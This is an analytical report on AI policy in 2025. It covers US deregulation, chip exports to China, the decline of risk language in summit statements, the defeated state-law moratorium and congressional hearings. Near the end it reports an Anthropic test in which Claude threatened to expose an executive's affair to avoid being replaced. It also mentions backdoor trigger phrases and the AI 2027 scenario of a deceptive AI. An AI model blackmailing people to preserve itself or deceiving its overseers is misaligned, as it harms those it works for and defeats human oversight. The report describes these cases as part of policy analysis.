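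On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center would still make voluntary testing agreements with developers, but it would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden back doors in Chinese models and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

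MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented this as the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw "a deeper change in national priorities", from reducing long-term risk to speed and competitiveness. The list of duties partly supports both views. The center kept testing for weapons risks, as Anthropic had asked, and became the industry's main point of contact with the government, much like the "front door" OpenAI had wanted. But the list did not include loss of control, which Britain's institute had kept studying after a similar name change. The word "demonstrable" also makes it harder to justify work on dangers that may appear only in later systems.

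### What the Action Plan kept about catastrophic risk

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published on 23 July, opens with the claim that America is racing for "global dominance" in AI. Officials were to repeal rules that hindered AI, review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission had begun under Biden, and limit some AI funding for states with restrictive laws. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Insurance Journal (2025) noted that the plan did not address AGI.

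The AI Action Plan did address several catastrophic risks. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed its acknowledgement that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". CAISI was to work with developers to test for these risks, including whether systems could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The administration made a firmer demand on biosecurity than any it made of AI companies. It wanted to require federally funded laboratories to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened both orders and customers, and to enforce this requirement.

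The plan came closest to addressing loss of control in a section on research into interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control and robustness. There the White House admitted that researchers understood the inner workings of advanced AI poorly. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the stated concern was that unpredictable systems are difficult to use in high-stakes national security work. The same research could also help prevent a system from acting against its operators.

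Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, argued that many of these measures had support in both parties. Anthropic said that much of the plan matched its own recommendations, though it still wanted strict export controls and transparency rules. Brookings was more critical, arguing that the administration was gutting the National Science Foundation while relying on it for much of the research. The plan also did not require companies to submit models for testing, or to hold a model back if the results were bad.

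### Two meanings of winning

Winning the race can mean reaching AGI first. Training such a system takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, so on this view the United States should keep them from China. Winning can also mean creating a world that, in the words of Trump's adviser David Sacks, "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". On this view, the United States should sell the whole stack of chips, models and software as widely as possible.

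People who expected AGI soon tended to favour denying China computing power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. If no decisive breakthrough is coming, a lead of a year or two in computing power matters less than winning customers who stay for decades. Brad Smith of Microsoft told the Senate that the race would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted, since 78% of people live outside the US and China.

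The two goals are compatible when a country such as Poland buys the chips and they stay there, but they led to different rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration had limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, partly to prevent smuggling into China. Anthropic wanted to tighten part of this "diffusion rule", while Smith wanted to remove its caps. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May.

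The goals of selling American chips and restricting their export conflict when the customer is China. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to comply with Biden's export limits. The H20 is weaker than Nvidia's best chips for the first stage of training, but Anthropic pointed out that it is very good at generating text. Developers need that ability to serve users and to train reasoning models such as R1, which learn from their own answers. The administration stopped H20 sales to China in April and allowed them again in July, about a week before it published a plan that promised stricter enforcement of chip controls.

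Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to do without them. Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Security specialists, including former officials from Trump's first administration, wrote to Lutnick that the sales were "a strategic misstep". In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the chips, a payment that neither theory of winning required.

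Lutnick's plan depended on China buying the chips. Chinese officials, angered by his remark about addiction, told developers to avoid the H20, and Phenomenal World reports that the country's internet regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether. Beijing evidently cared a great deal about self-sufficiency, which counts against the idea that sales would make China dependent. But it would also be odd for a government in a desperate race to AGI to turn down useful chips, unless it was holding out for better ones.

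On 2 December Tarun Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, urged a Senate subcommittee to keep better chips from China. He had worked on the 2022 chip controls under Biden and was now Anthropic's head of national security. He also wanted to spread American AI around the world, but insisted that "America should not power China's AI stack". Citing testimony by Lutnick and another official, he said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and were probably produced in 100 times the quantity. That implies about 400 times as much new computing power, so selling China 1% of those chips would give it about four times as much computing power as its own factories supplied.

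Chhabra asked senators to resist sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Six days later Trump announced that he would allow them in return for 25% of the revenue. He continued to withhold Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. The administration still accepted that some chips were too powerful to sell to China, but it chose to gain Chinese customers for the H200 rather than deny China the chip.

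### Who paid to promote the race

Several well-funded groups were telling voters and legislators that the United States was in a race with China over AI. One of them, the American Edge Project, is a nonprofit that receives funding from Meta and does not have to name its donors. In 2025 it ran advertisements on Facebook and television about protecting "America's competitive edge". Its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and let China "surge ahead".

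Meta also set up two super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. It put $20 million into one that focuses on California and tens of millions into another that supports friendly candidates for state office elsewhere.

Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, launched a third committee, Leading the Future, in August. Its other backers included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, and the investor Ron Conway. According to Transformer, the committee raised more than $100 million. Its stated aims were to elect candidates who favour AI development and to fight policies that would help China reach "global AI superiority". In November it chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

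Leading the Future appeared a month after the Action Plan, so its money cannot have produced the plan. The political committees are better evidence of an effort to defend the policy in Congress and the states. Appointments gave the industry a more direct way to influence the plan. Michael Kratsios, who signed its introduction with Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Sacks was a technology investor, and Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

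### Whether deregulation makes a country safer

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts that AI poses real problems for national security and asks whether removing safeguards would solve them. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would. This belief depends on three assumptions: that a faster country gains a lasting lead, that regulation greatly slows innovation, and that the added speed helps national security more than the lost safety harms it.

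Abiri rejects all three. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in 13 months, so a country that deregulated would give up lasting protection for a brief advantage. On the cost of rules, he relies largely on research into environmental regulation, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness and sometimes more innovation. On security, he argues that each country's attempt to get ahead would leave all of them less safe. He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier in the near term, then to spread the ability to make biological weapons, and in the long term to encourage governments to deploy AGI they cannot control.

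Abiri's first point can support either side. If leads last only months, being ahead is worth less, but a rule that delays a model by a few months is also more likely to make a country lose its lead. Supporters of chip controls could also argue that the shrinking gap is a reason to tighten them. The environmental evidence is also a weak guide to an industry that changes this quickly. His argument about security is stronger, because an American company's lead does not stop a terrorist from misusing its model.

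The R Street Institute argued for the administration's approach at three House hearings between April and June. It said that European rules and more than 1,000 state AI bills were burdening American developers at a time when DeepSeek had shown that China was close behind. It warned that if American companies fell behind, other countries would adopt Chinese products that reflected the Communist Party's practices of surveillance and censorship. It recommended lighter rules, open models, more energy and a pause on state regulation. Altman had said at the Senate hearing that governments should not set standards before the industry had worked out what they should be.

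Conflicting state laws could be costly, especially for small companies, although most bills never become law and many had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The administration had also kept some testing, so Abiri's phrase about abandoning safety oversight overstates what it did. But the argument about conflicting laws does not apply equally to every safeguard. The leading companies had already promised many of the tests that SB 1047 would have required, so dropping the requirement could have saved them little time if they kept their promises.

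Abiri's claim that one country's deregulation weakens caution elsewhere is hard to test. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. Sacks told Transformer that one Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

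## How far catastrophic-risk language fell in official statements, 2023–2025

The Chinese participant who complained to Samm Sacks about the Action Plan objected to a single line. Foreign officials read such lines closely because governments often bargain over the wording of what they publish. Official statements also come out repeatedly and in similar forms, so comparing them can show whether elite language changed. In the AI summit statements, "risk" became 92% less frequent and "safety" about half as frequent between Bletchley in November 2023 and Paris in February 2025. "Catastrophic" disappeared, though it had appeared only once in the Bletchley statement.

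### Four statements from three summits

The summit statements allow the fairest comparison because governments wrote them all for one series of meetings. The UK Government published the Bletchley Declaration. In Seoul, leaders agreed on a short text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The next day, ministers from a larger group of countries agreed on a longer one, published in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement with a list of signatories.

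The table gives uses per 1,000 words, with the number of uses in brackets. These are hand counts of the official texts, excluding titles, headings and closing lists of countries. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based", and "opportunity" includes "opportunities".

| Statement | Words | Safety | Risk | Catastrophic | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 1,135 | 10.6 (12) | 15.9 (18) | 0.9 (1) | 2.6 (3) |
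| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 680 | 11.8 (8) | 5.9 (4) | 0 | 2.9 (2) |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 1,770 | 11.3 (20) | 12.4 (22) | 0 | 0 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 795 | 5.0 (4) | 1.3 (1) | 0 | 1.3 (1) |

None of the four contains "loss of control", "competition" or "race".

The word "risk" appears 18 times in the 1,135-word Bletchley Declaration, or 15.9 times per 1,000 words. It appears once in the 795-word Paris statement, or 1.3 times per 1,000 words, a fall of 92%. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) put the declaration at about 1,300 words, presumably including the title and the list of countries. Using that length, the fall is still 91%.

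If the Paris statement had used "risk" as often as the Bletchley declaration did, the word would have appeared 12 or 13 times. A gap that large is unlikely to be an accident of drafting. "Safety" would have appeared about eight times instead of four, a gap that a couple of extra sentences could have closed.

The Paris statement uses "safety" four times, but that count understates the change in language. One use is part of the name of the Bletchley summit, and another praises the cooperation on AI safety at the earlier summits. A third is in a list of subjects for "global reflection" that also includes gender equality and linguistic diversity. The fourth is in "Trust and Safety", a term online platforms use for content moderation. The only risk the signatories named was to "information integrity".

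Of the 29 Bletchley signatories, counting the European Union, 23 also signed in Paris, including China, France, India and Japan, so a change in signatories does not explain the drop in catastrophic-risk language. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* mentions a reported American demand to leave out existential risk. That probably does not explain the drop either, because the draft of 30 January that Transformer published already had the same four uses of "safety" and single use of "risk" as the final statement.

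As risk language declined, use of "sustainable" rose from 2.6 per 1,000 words in the Bletchley statement to 7.5 in the Paris one, but the statements did not turn to race language. The rise of "sustainable" fits the French hosts' choice of themes. Joint statements also leave little room for race language, since China signed both texts and rivals are unlikely to sign a promise to beat each other. The decline of risk language and the rise of race language were therefore partly separate changes in different kinds of document.

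The date of the decline depends on which Seoul text from May 2024 one uses. The ministers' statement is the better guide to what governments were then willing to say about danger, because it went into much more detail. "Risk" was 22% less frequent there than at Bletchley, and most of the decline came in the nine months after Seoul. In the leaders' text, issued a day earlier, "risk" was already 63% less frequent than at Bletchley, which seems to support Pérez-Urbina's view that the addition of innovation to the Seoul agenda was an early sign of the shift. But "safety" was slightly more frequent in both Seoul texts than at Bletchley.

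### Where counting goes wrong

*When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) tested how badly a keyword measure can fail, using 85 interviews with four commentators on economics, investment and geopolitics. The interviews had nothing to do with AI policy. Chen first counted words such as "always" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty. By that measure, all four commentators sounded more certain in the months when they were more negative.

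A language model then classified every sentence in context, and the pattern mostly disappeared. For the investor Ray Dalio, the correlation between negativity and certainty fell from 0.85 to 0.21. Of the 547 Dalio sentences that the word list had flagged as certain, the model classified 223 (40.8%) as hedged or neutral. In one of those, Dalio said he could be "never absolutely totally confident".

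Chen checked the model against a second model rather than human coders, so the 40.8% is how often the two methods disagreed, not a proven error rate. Topic words such as "safety" are probably also easier to count than words for certainty. Still, all three kinds of error Chen describes occur in statements about AI.

Word counts can mislead in three ways. First, they don't account for grammar. When JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, he added one to his speech's count for "safety". Second, they don't distinguish between meanings of the same word. The Seoul ministers' 20 uses of "safety" include one in their hope that AI would strengthen "social safety nets". Third, they miss ideas expressed in words that aren't on the list, which can reverse a conclusion.

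In their Seoul statement, ministers wrote that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They gave deception, manipulation and replication without human permission as ways this could happen, and acknowledged the need to prevent "misalignment". The passage describes losing control of AI but doesn't use the terms "loss of control" or "catastrophic", so a count of those terms would not include it.

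Catastrophic-risk language became more precise between Bletchley and Seoul, even though a count of these two terms shows a fall from one use to none. At Bletchley, governments had written only of "unintended issues of control", which a search for "loss of control" also misses. The Seoul ministers also named chemical and biological weapons, and they used the word "severe", which does not appear in the Bletchley text, eight times.

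The word "safety" is an ambiguous measure of catastrophic-risk language, because it can refer to bias, faulty products or mass death. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) examined official texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025 to find which words occurred near "safety", within a span of 15 words, more often than chance would predict. The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a count of "safety" in an English translation partly reflects the translator's choices.

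Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating fundamentally different things under the same name, but word associations cannot establish that much. They also pooled the three years, so their results cannot show change over time. The results still give good reason to doubt that governments that all endorse "AI safety" have the same danger in mind.

### The G7 and NATO

Kraus found that the G7 leaders never used the word "safety" in their *Statement on AI for Prosperity* of June 2025, and the official text confirms this. In about 1,750 words, including an annex on helping businesses adopt AI, the G7 (2025) used "opportunity" five times (2.9 per 1,000 words) and "risk" once (0.6). The one risk mentioned was that developing countries might suffer disruption or be excluded from the technology. The leaders did not use "catastrophic", "loss of control", "competition" or "race",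 but they used "competitiveness" four times.

The G7 had sounded quite different in 2023, when its code of conduct was mostly about reducing risk. In 2024 the tone was mixed. Pope Francis told the leaders' summit that lethal autonomous weapons should be banned, and even a G7 paper on AI and tourism had several pages on potential risks.

The two documents had different purposes, however. The code was guidance for developers of advanced systems, whereas the 2025 statement was largely about persuading small companies and government offices to use AI. Canada held the presidency in 2025, and the host has a large say in a summit's topics. Even in 2023, a statement about prosperity would probably have contained little about safety.

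In 2024 the G7 adopted an action plan for "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" at work. A year later its leaders wanted AI that was "secure, responsible, and trustworthy". The word "safe" appears in their 2025 statement only in the title of the 2024 plan. Officials copy such phrases from one text to the next, so somebody probably removed "safe" on purpose. The 2025 statement also uses "negative externalities", an economists' term for harm to third parties, four times. Two of those uses concern energy, and the other two are general enough to cover any harm, from minor to catastrophic.

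Kraus describes the G7 as having come full circle. Its statements on AI from 2016 to 2018 focused on benefits, as the 2025 statement did, which suggests that 2023 was exceptional and that a comparison starting that year begins near the peak of concern. But in 2018 the leaders did promise to encourage companies to deal with "safety", bias and potential misuse, and the 2025 statement put less emphasis on these issues than the 2018 one had.

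NATO's texts changed in a similar direction, according to Kraus. In 2023 a NATO review board began work on a standard to certify that new AI projects complied with international law and the alliance's values. The revised AI strategy of 2024 had a section on the risks of misuse. In 2025 NATO summarised a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need for them. It said members had to "win the technology adoption race", and that this required some "acquisition and procedural risks".

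NATO was saying that members should accept these risks, so it would be a mistake to treat this use of "risks" as a sign of caution, as a simple word count would. Kraus takes the passage to suggest more tolerance for the risks of new technology in general, including AI. That is possible, but the risks NATO named are those of buying equipment quickly, and the plan is not specifically about AI. The passage is better evidence of race language than of a change in views about catastrophic risk. NATO could write openly about winning because, unlike the summit governments, its members did not need China's signature.

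### Biden's order and Trump's plan

The two main American documents are harder to compare. Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) is roughly 20,000 words long and consists mostly of instructions to agencies. *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan*, from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, describes the Action Plan of July 2025 as a 28-page list of recommendations.

The part of the order most like a policy plan is its first two sections, where Biden set out his purpose and principles in about 1,570 words. A hand count of those sections gives:

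- "risk": 15 uses, or 9.6 per 1,000 words
- "opportunity": six uses, or 3.8
- "safety": three uses, or 1.9
- "competition": three uses, or 1.9
- "catastrophic", "loss of control" and "race": none.

This measure plainly understates the concern with safety in Biden's order. By this measure, the Paris statement was more than twice as concerned with safety as the order's opening, even though the order required developers to report their safety tests. Biden's first principle was that AI "must be safe and secure", but the count includes only the noun "safety". One of his three uses of that noun refers to health and safety at work. All three uses of "competition" are about markets, such as the danger that large companies will shut out small ones. The order's definition of dangerous models includes those that could evade human control through deception, but it contains none of the terms "safety",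 "catastrophic" or "loss of control".

The Action Plan uses "race" in its title, *Winning the Race*, and once in the quotation from Trump at the front. One use in that 86-word quotation amounts to 11.6 per 1,000 words, about the same as the rate of "safety" in the Seoul text, but a rate based on so short a passage means almost nothing.

Biden and Trump both wrote of America's "competitors", but Biden treated them as countries to bring into an agreement and Trump as countries to defeat. Biden wanted to promote principles of AI safety and security with other nations, "including our competitors". In the quotation that the White House put at the front of the plan, Trump warned that "our global competitors race to exploit these technologies" and called for "unquestioned and unchallenged" American dominance. Counting the word "competitors" in these two passages would not show this change.

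Counting the word "risk" in the Action Plan would not measure concern about catastrophe either, because some of the plan's risk language is about competing with other countries. IAPP's *AI in every home* lists foreign competition among the main AI risks the administration highlighted. The word "security" also partly replaced "safety". One of the plan's headings, as Byte Back lists them, is about evaluating "National Security Risks in Frontier Models". Trump attacked Biden's "crazy rules" when he presented the plan, but the language changed more than the testing did. Whitford (2025), in *On AI security risks, US plan shows overlap between Trump, Biden*, found some continuity in how the two administrations approached the study and testing of advanced models.

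### A million and a half speeches

Summit statements are few and short, so a large collection of political speech could be a better guide. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches by government speakers and members of 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. They used keywords only to find 19,411 speeches that might be about AI or automation. A language model then classified these in context, identifying 5,317 that concerned work and recording whether the speaker saw AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response they proposed. Classifying speeches in context avoids many of the errors that Chen describes. When a human coder independently judged 538 speeches, the model's classifications of relevance matched the coder's in 97.8% of cases.

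The share of all speeches that mentioned AI or automation rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. In the speeches about work, 55.2% of the responses speakers proposed were to encourage and invest in AI, and 21.8% were to regulate or restrict it. Competitiveness and innovation made up 37.8% of the opportunities speakers presented, and falling behind in the AI economy made up 14.8% of the threats.

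Chueri and Törnberg recorded threats such as lost jobs, surveillance by employers and gaps in skills, not catastrophic risks. Their sample would have excluded a speech about human extinction unless the speaker also mentioned work. The study therefore cannot show whether parliamentarians became less worried about catastrophe.

It does show that they had not lost interest in AI. Because work took up a growing part of the debate, AI speeches on other subjects rose more slowly than AI speeches overall, from about 0.9% of all speeches to 1.1%. Those figures include any speeches purely about catastrophe.

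Chueri and Törnberg also found that speakers from governing parties were more likely than opposition speakers to present AI as an opportunity, after allowing for country, year and type of party. Nobody has shown that the same difference exists for catastrophic risk. If it does, summit statements make elites as a whole look more optimistic than they were, because those statements come only from governments.

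### Official texts that kept the warnings

Some official texts moved the other way. In January 2025, two weeks before the Paris summit, more than 90 experts published the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the study led by Yoshua Bengio that governments had welcomed at Bletchley. Its foreword, on behalf of Britain and France, called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" but also promised action to "master the risks" and "no adoption of this technology without safety". The French government thus endorsed a plain statement about safety within days of drafting a summit text that barely mentioned danger.

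The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities followed in May 2025. It came out of a conference Singapore hosted, where researchers from the United States, China and other countries agreed on problems for safety research to tackle, including how to keep control of powerful systems. Kraus mentions both documents but considers them exceptions to the trend.

The government-backed scientific reports are better evidence that governments still supported work on catastrophic risk than of what ministers believed, because scientists wrote them and no government had to accept their conclusions. The European Union's legal duties for developers of the most capable models, which cover loss of control, are stronger evidence. They began to apply in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit and two months after the G7 leaders left "safety" out of their statement.

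Experts kept writing about risk after the politicians introducing their work had stopped. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI and online safety, welcomed a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and looked forward to "security, opportunity and growth". The foreword does not contain the word "risk", and "safety" appears only in the report's title and Narayan's job title.

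## Renewed elite concern about AI risk during 2025

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives voted to ban states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The ban was a short passage in President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and its supporters defended it largely as a way to beat China. The White House and the Republican leaders of both chambers backed it. It was also the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to one to remove it.

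### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had first proposed the ban in 2024, according to AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. It was an unusual kind of preemption (federal law overriding state law) because Congress would not have replaced the state rules with a national one. Perrigo and Chow (2025) report in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* that critics pointed out Congress had passed no significant new technology rules in decades, so the result might have been no AI regulation at all.

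Few people noticed the ban until the House had passed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was in it.

Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a budget but excludes measures that are mainly about something else. Ted Cruz, who led the effort, therefore made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money. He said states with AI laws would lose only their share of a new $500 million fund, but opponents read his text differently and warned that the whole $42 billion programme was at risk. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), the condition backfired because it gave opponents a new argument and brought closer scrutiny from the official who rules on Senate procedure.

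By late June, 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states had objected to the ban, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Cruz then made a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the loudest Republican opponent. They cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. About 140 advocacy groups replied that companies could use this vague wording to challenge nearly any state law in court. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with an influential podcast, phoned Blackburn to object. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the ban, which the Senate adopted after four in the morning.

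The tally exaggerates the opposition to the ban. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* quotes Neil Chilson, a policy analyst who supported the ban, as writing that Republican leaders had already lost and wanted a unanimous vote to reunite the party before it passed the budget. Even Cruz voted to remove the ban. Thom Tillis, the only senator to vote against removing it, may have done so by mistake, according to Perrigo and Chow's source.

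Counting the known dissenters gives a better estimate of the real opposition to the ban, which was probably between 52 and 56 votes, enough to win but far from unanimous. If all 47 Democrats and allied independents opposed it, they needed four Republicans, and they had at least five: Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul, Ron Johnson and Susan Collins. A few days earlier, Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* had listed four more Republicans as unhappy or undecided.

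### Why the ban's opponents voted against it

Very few of the people who decided the outcome spoke about catastrophic risk. Blackburn, whose state is home to Nashville's music industry, said the ban would let big technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). Cantwell spoke about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

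The 17 Republican governors (2025) mentioned copyright, sexual images of children and a Utah law that makes companies disclose when people are talking to an AI. They also objected to Congress taking powers from the states without a public debate. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, worried about a child-protection law that the state had just passed. Woolf explains in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the Texas legislature would not meet again for two years, so it could not quickly have repaired the damage.

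Greene came closer to the catastrophic-risk framing, writing that "we have no idea what AI will be capable of" and that tying the states' hands for ten years was potentially dangerous. Bannon objected on states' rights grounds, but he had also been telling his listeners about AI that improves itself beyond human control. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, welcomed the vote and said that company heads admitted they could not control what they were building. None of the five Republicans who provided the majority is on record as citing loss of control as the main reason for their vote.

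Politicians may have privately worried about catastrophe but chosen a more popular argument. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A senator who feared loss of control would have had good reason to talk about children instead. But Blackburn had worked on online child safety for years, and the governors were defending laws their own states had passed, so there is little reason to suspect them of a hidden motive.

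Appeals to competition with China failed in this fight. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, the group partly funded by Meta, said after the vote that China would benefit, and Cruz said on the Senate floor that China would be pleased. The opponents also wanted the United States to lead in AI. The governors supported Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", and Cantwell wanted a federal framework that would speed up American leadership. They disagreed only with the claim that this competition justified removing every state protection while Congress offered nothing in return.

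People who feared an AI catastrophe benefited from the result, whatever the motives behind it. California and New York were both working on laws about the most powerful models, and the ban would have discouraged or blocked those laws.

### Two races at the House China committee

Six days before the Senate vote, Mark Beall told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) that the United States was in two races with China. Beall had helped to launch the Pentagon's AI centre and was now president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. The committee was set up to deal with competition from the CCP, and its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, opened the hearing by calling AI the centre of "a new Cold War" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

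Beall's first race was for commercial dominance, which he called the ancient game of great-power politics "played with new pieces". He said America should win it by exporting its technology, cutting bureaucracy and stopping chip smuggling. The second was the race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of it whichever country built it. He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure that risk. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he wanted a narrow dialogue with China about limits that each side could verify.

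Separating the two races removes an ambiguity in much of the talk about winning, because a country can sell more chips and still lose control of a superintelligence. But both races depend on the same companies, chips and research, so Beall's advice to accelerate in the first could shorten the time available in the second.

In the written testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives, Beall wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that a treaty might be necessary. When he spoke, he left out both remarks and changed "existential crisis" to "crisis", which suggests that he thought a committee devoted to beating China would have limited tolerance for such warnings.

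Several members discussed the second race. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a film clip of people fighting a rogue AI army and said that whether AI is American or Chinese, "it should not be released until we know it is safe". He was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, requested a written answer on whether "a loss of control by any nation-state, including our own" could create an independent AI that every country would have to contend with.

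Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment by Anthropic. The company had its model Claude act as an assistant at a fictional firm and read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive kept it running. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told Dunn not to worry, because American companies looked for such behaviour and published what they found. Clark added that a model could also behave well until a trigger phrase set off harmful behaviour, and that checking one model for this would take a team about a month. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

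Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was concerned that AI would soon do its own research and solve problems in ways people could not control. He asked what red line China must not cross. Beall answered that, in any country, the danger starts when a system can build its own successors.

Four of the 14 members who spoke, two from each party, raised the possibility of AI escaping human control. Others took superintelligence seriously but focused on competition. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, expected the first country to build it to set the rules for the rest of the world, and wanted the United States to act with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", then asked whether getting safety right would slow America down.

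Clark said there was no trade-off so far, comparing AI safety to the seat belts and airbags that had helped to sell cars. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, answered "Absolutely" when Johnson asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow progress. Mahnken suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk, but Wasil and Durgin collected statements by Chinese scientists and standards bodies that show he was wrong. Clark's comparison with cars is limited because seat belts protect the buyer, whereas an AI-assisted biological weapon could harm people who were never customers.

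Transformer wrote that the members' awareness "would have been unthinkable just months ago". TheZvi was less impressed in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, because most of the talk was still about beating China. Even Clark, who called winning "necessary, but not sufficient", argued that the United States could manage dangerous behaviour in its own models but not in China's. When Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked whether some high-risk systems should have to undergo outside checks, Clark said it was too early.

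### A scenario and a book

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how superintelligence might arrive. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. In the story, AI takes over most AI research during 2027. Chinese spies steal an American model, which leaves the leading American company only a few months ahead of China. The company's researchers then find signs that their newest system is deceiving them, and have to decide whether to slow down.

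AI 2027 has two endings. If the company keeps racing, its AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. If the company slows down, it regains control of its AI, but a handful of people end up with enormous power. The China argument is central to the disaster, because the fear of losing a short lead over China persuades people to trust a system they have reason to suspect.

JD Vance said in May that he had read "AI 2027". Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he did not know, because if China did not also pause, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI. He hoped that Pope Leo XIV would provide the moral leadership on AI that he thought the American government could not. Vance had not mentioned loss of control in Paris three months earlier. He now treated it as a serious possibility, but he still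 weighed it against the danger of falling behind and did not commit to a remedy.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, followed in September. They run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on AI risk for over two decades. They argue that engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their goals, and that training rewards behaviour but leaves the systems' inner motives unknown. They conclude that a superintelligence would probably have strange goals, and would remove people as an obstacle or use up the resources people need. They want an international treaty to halt development, with inspectors monitoring even small collections of advanced chips.

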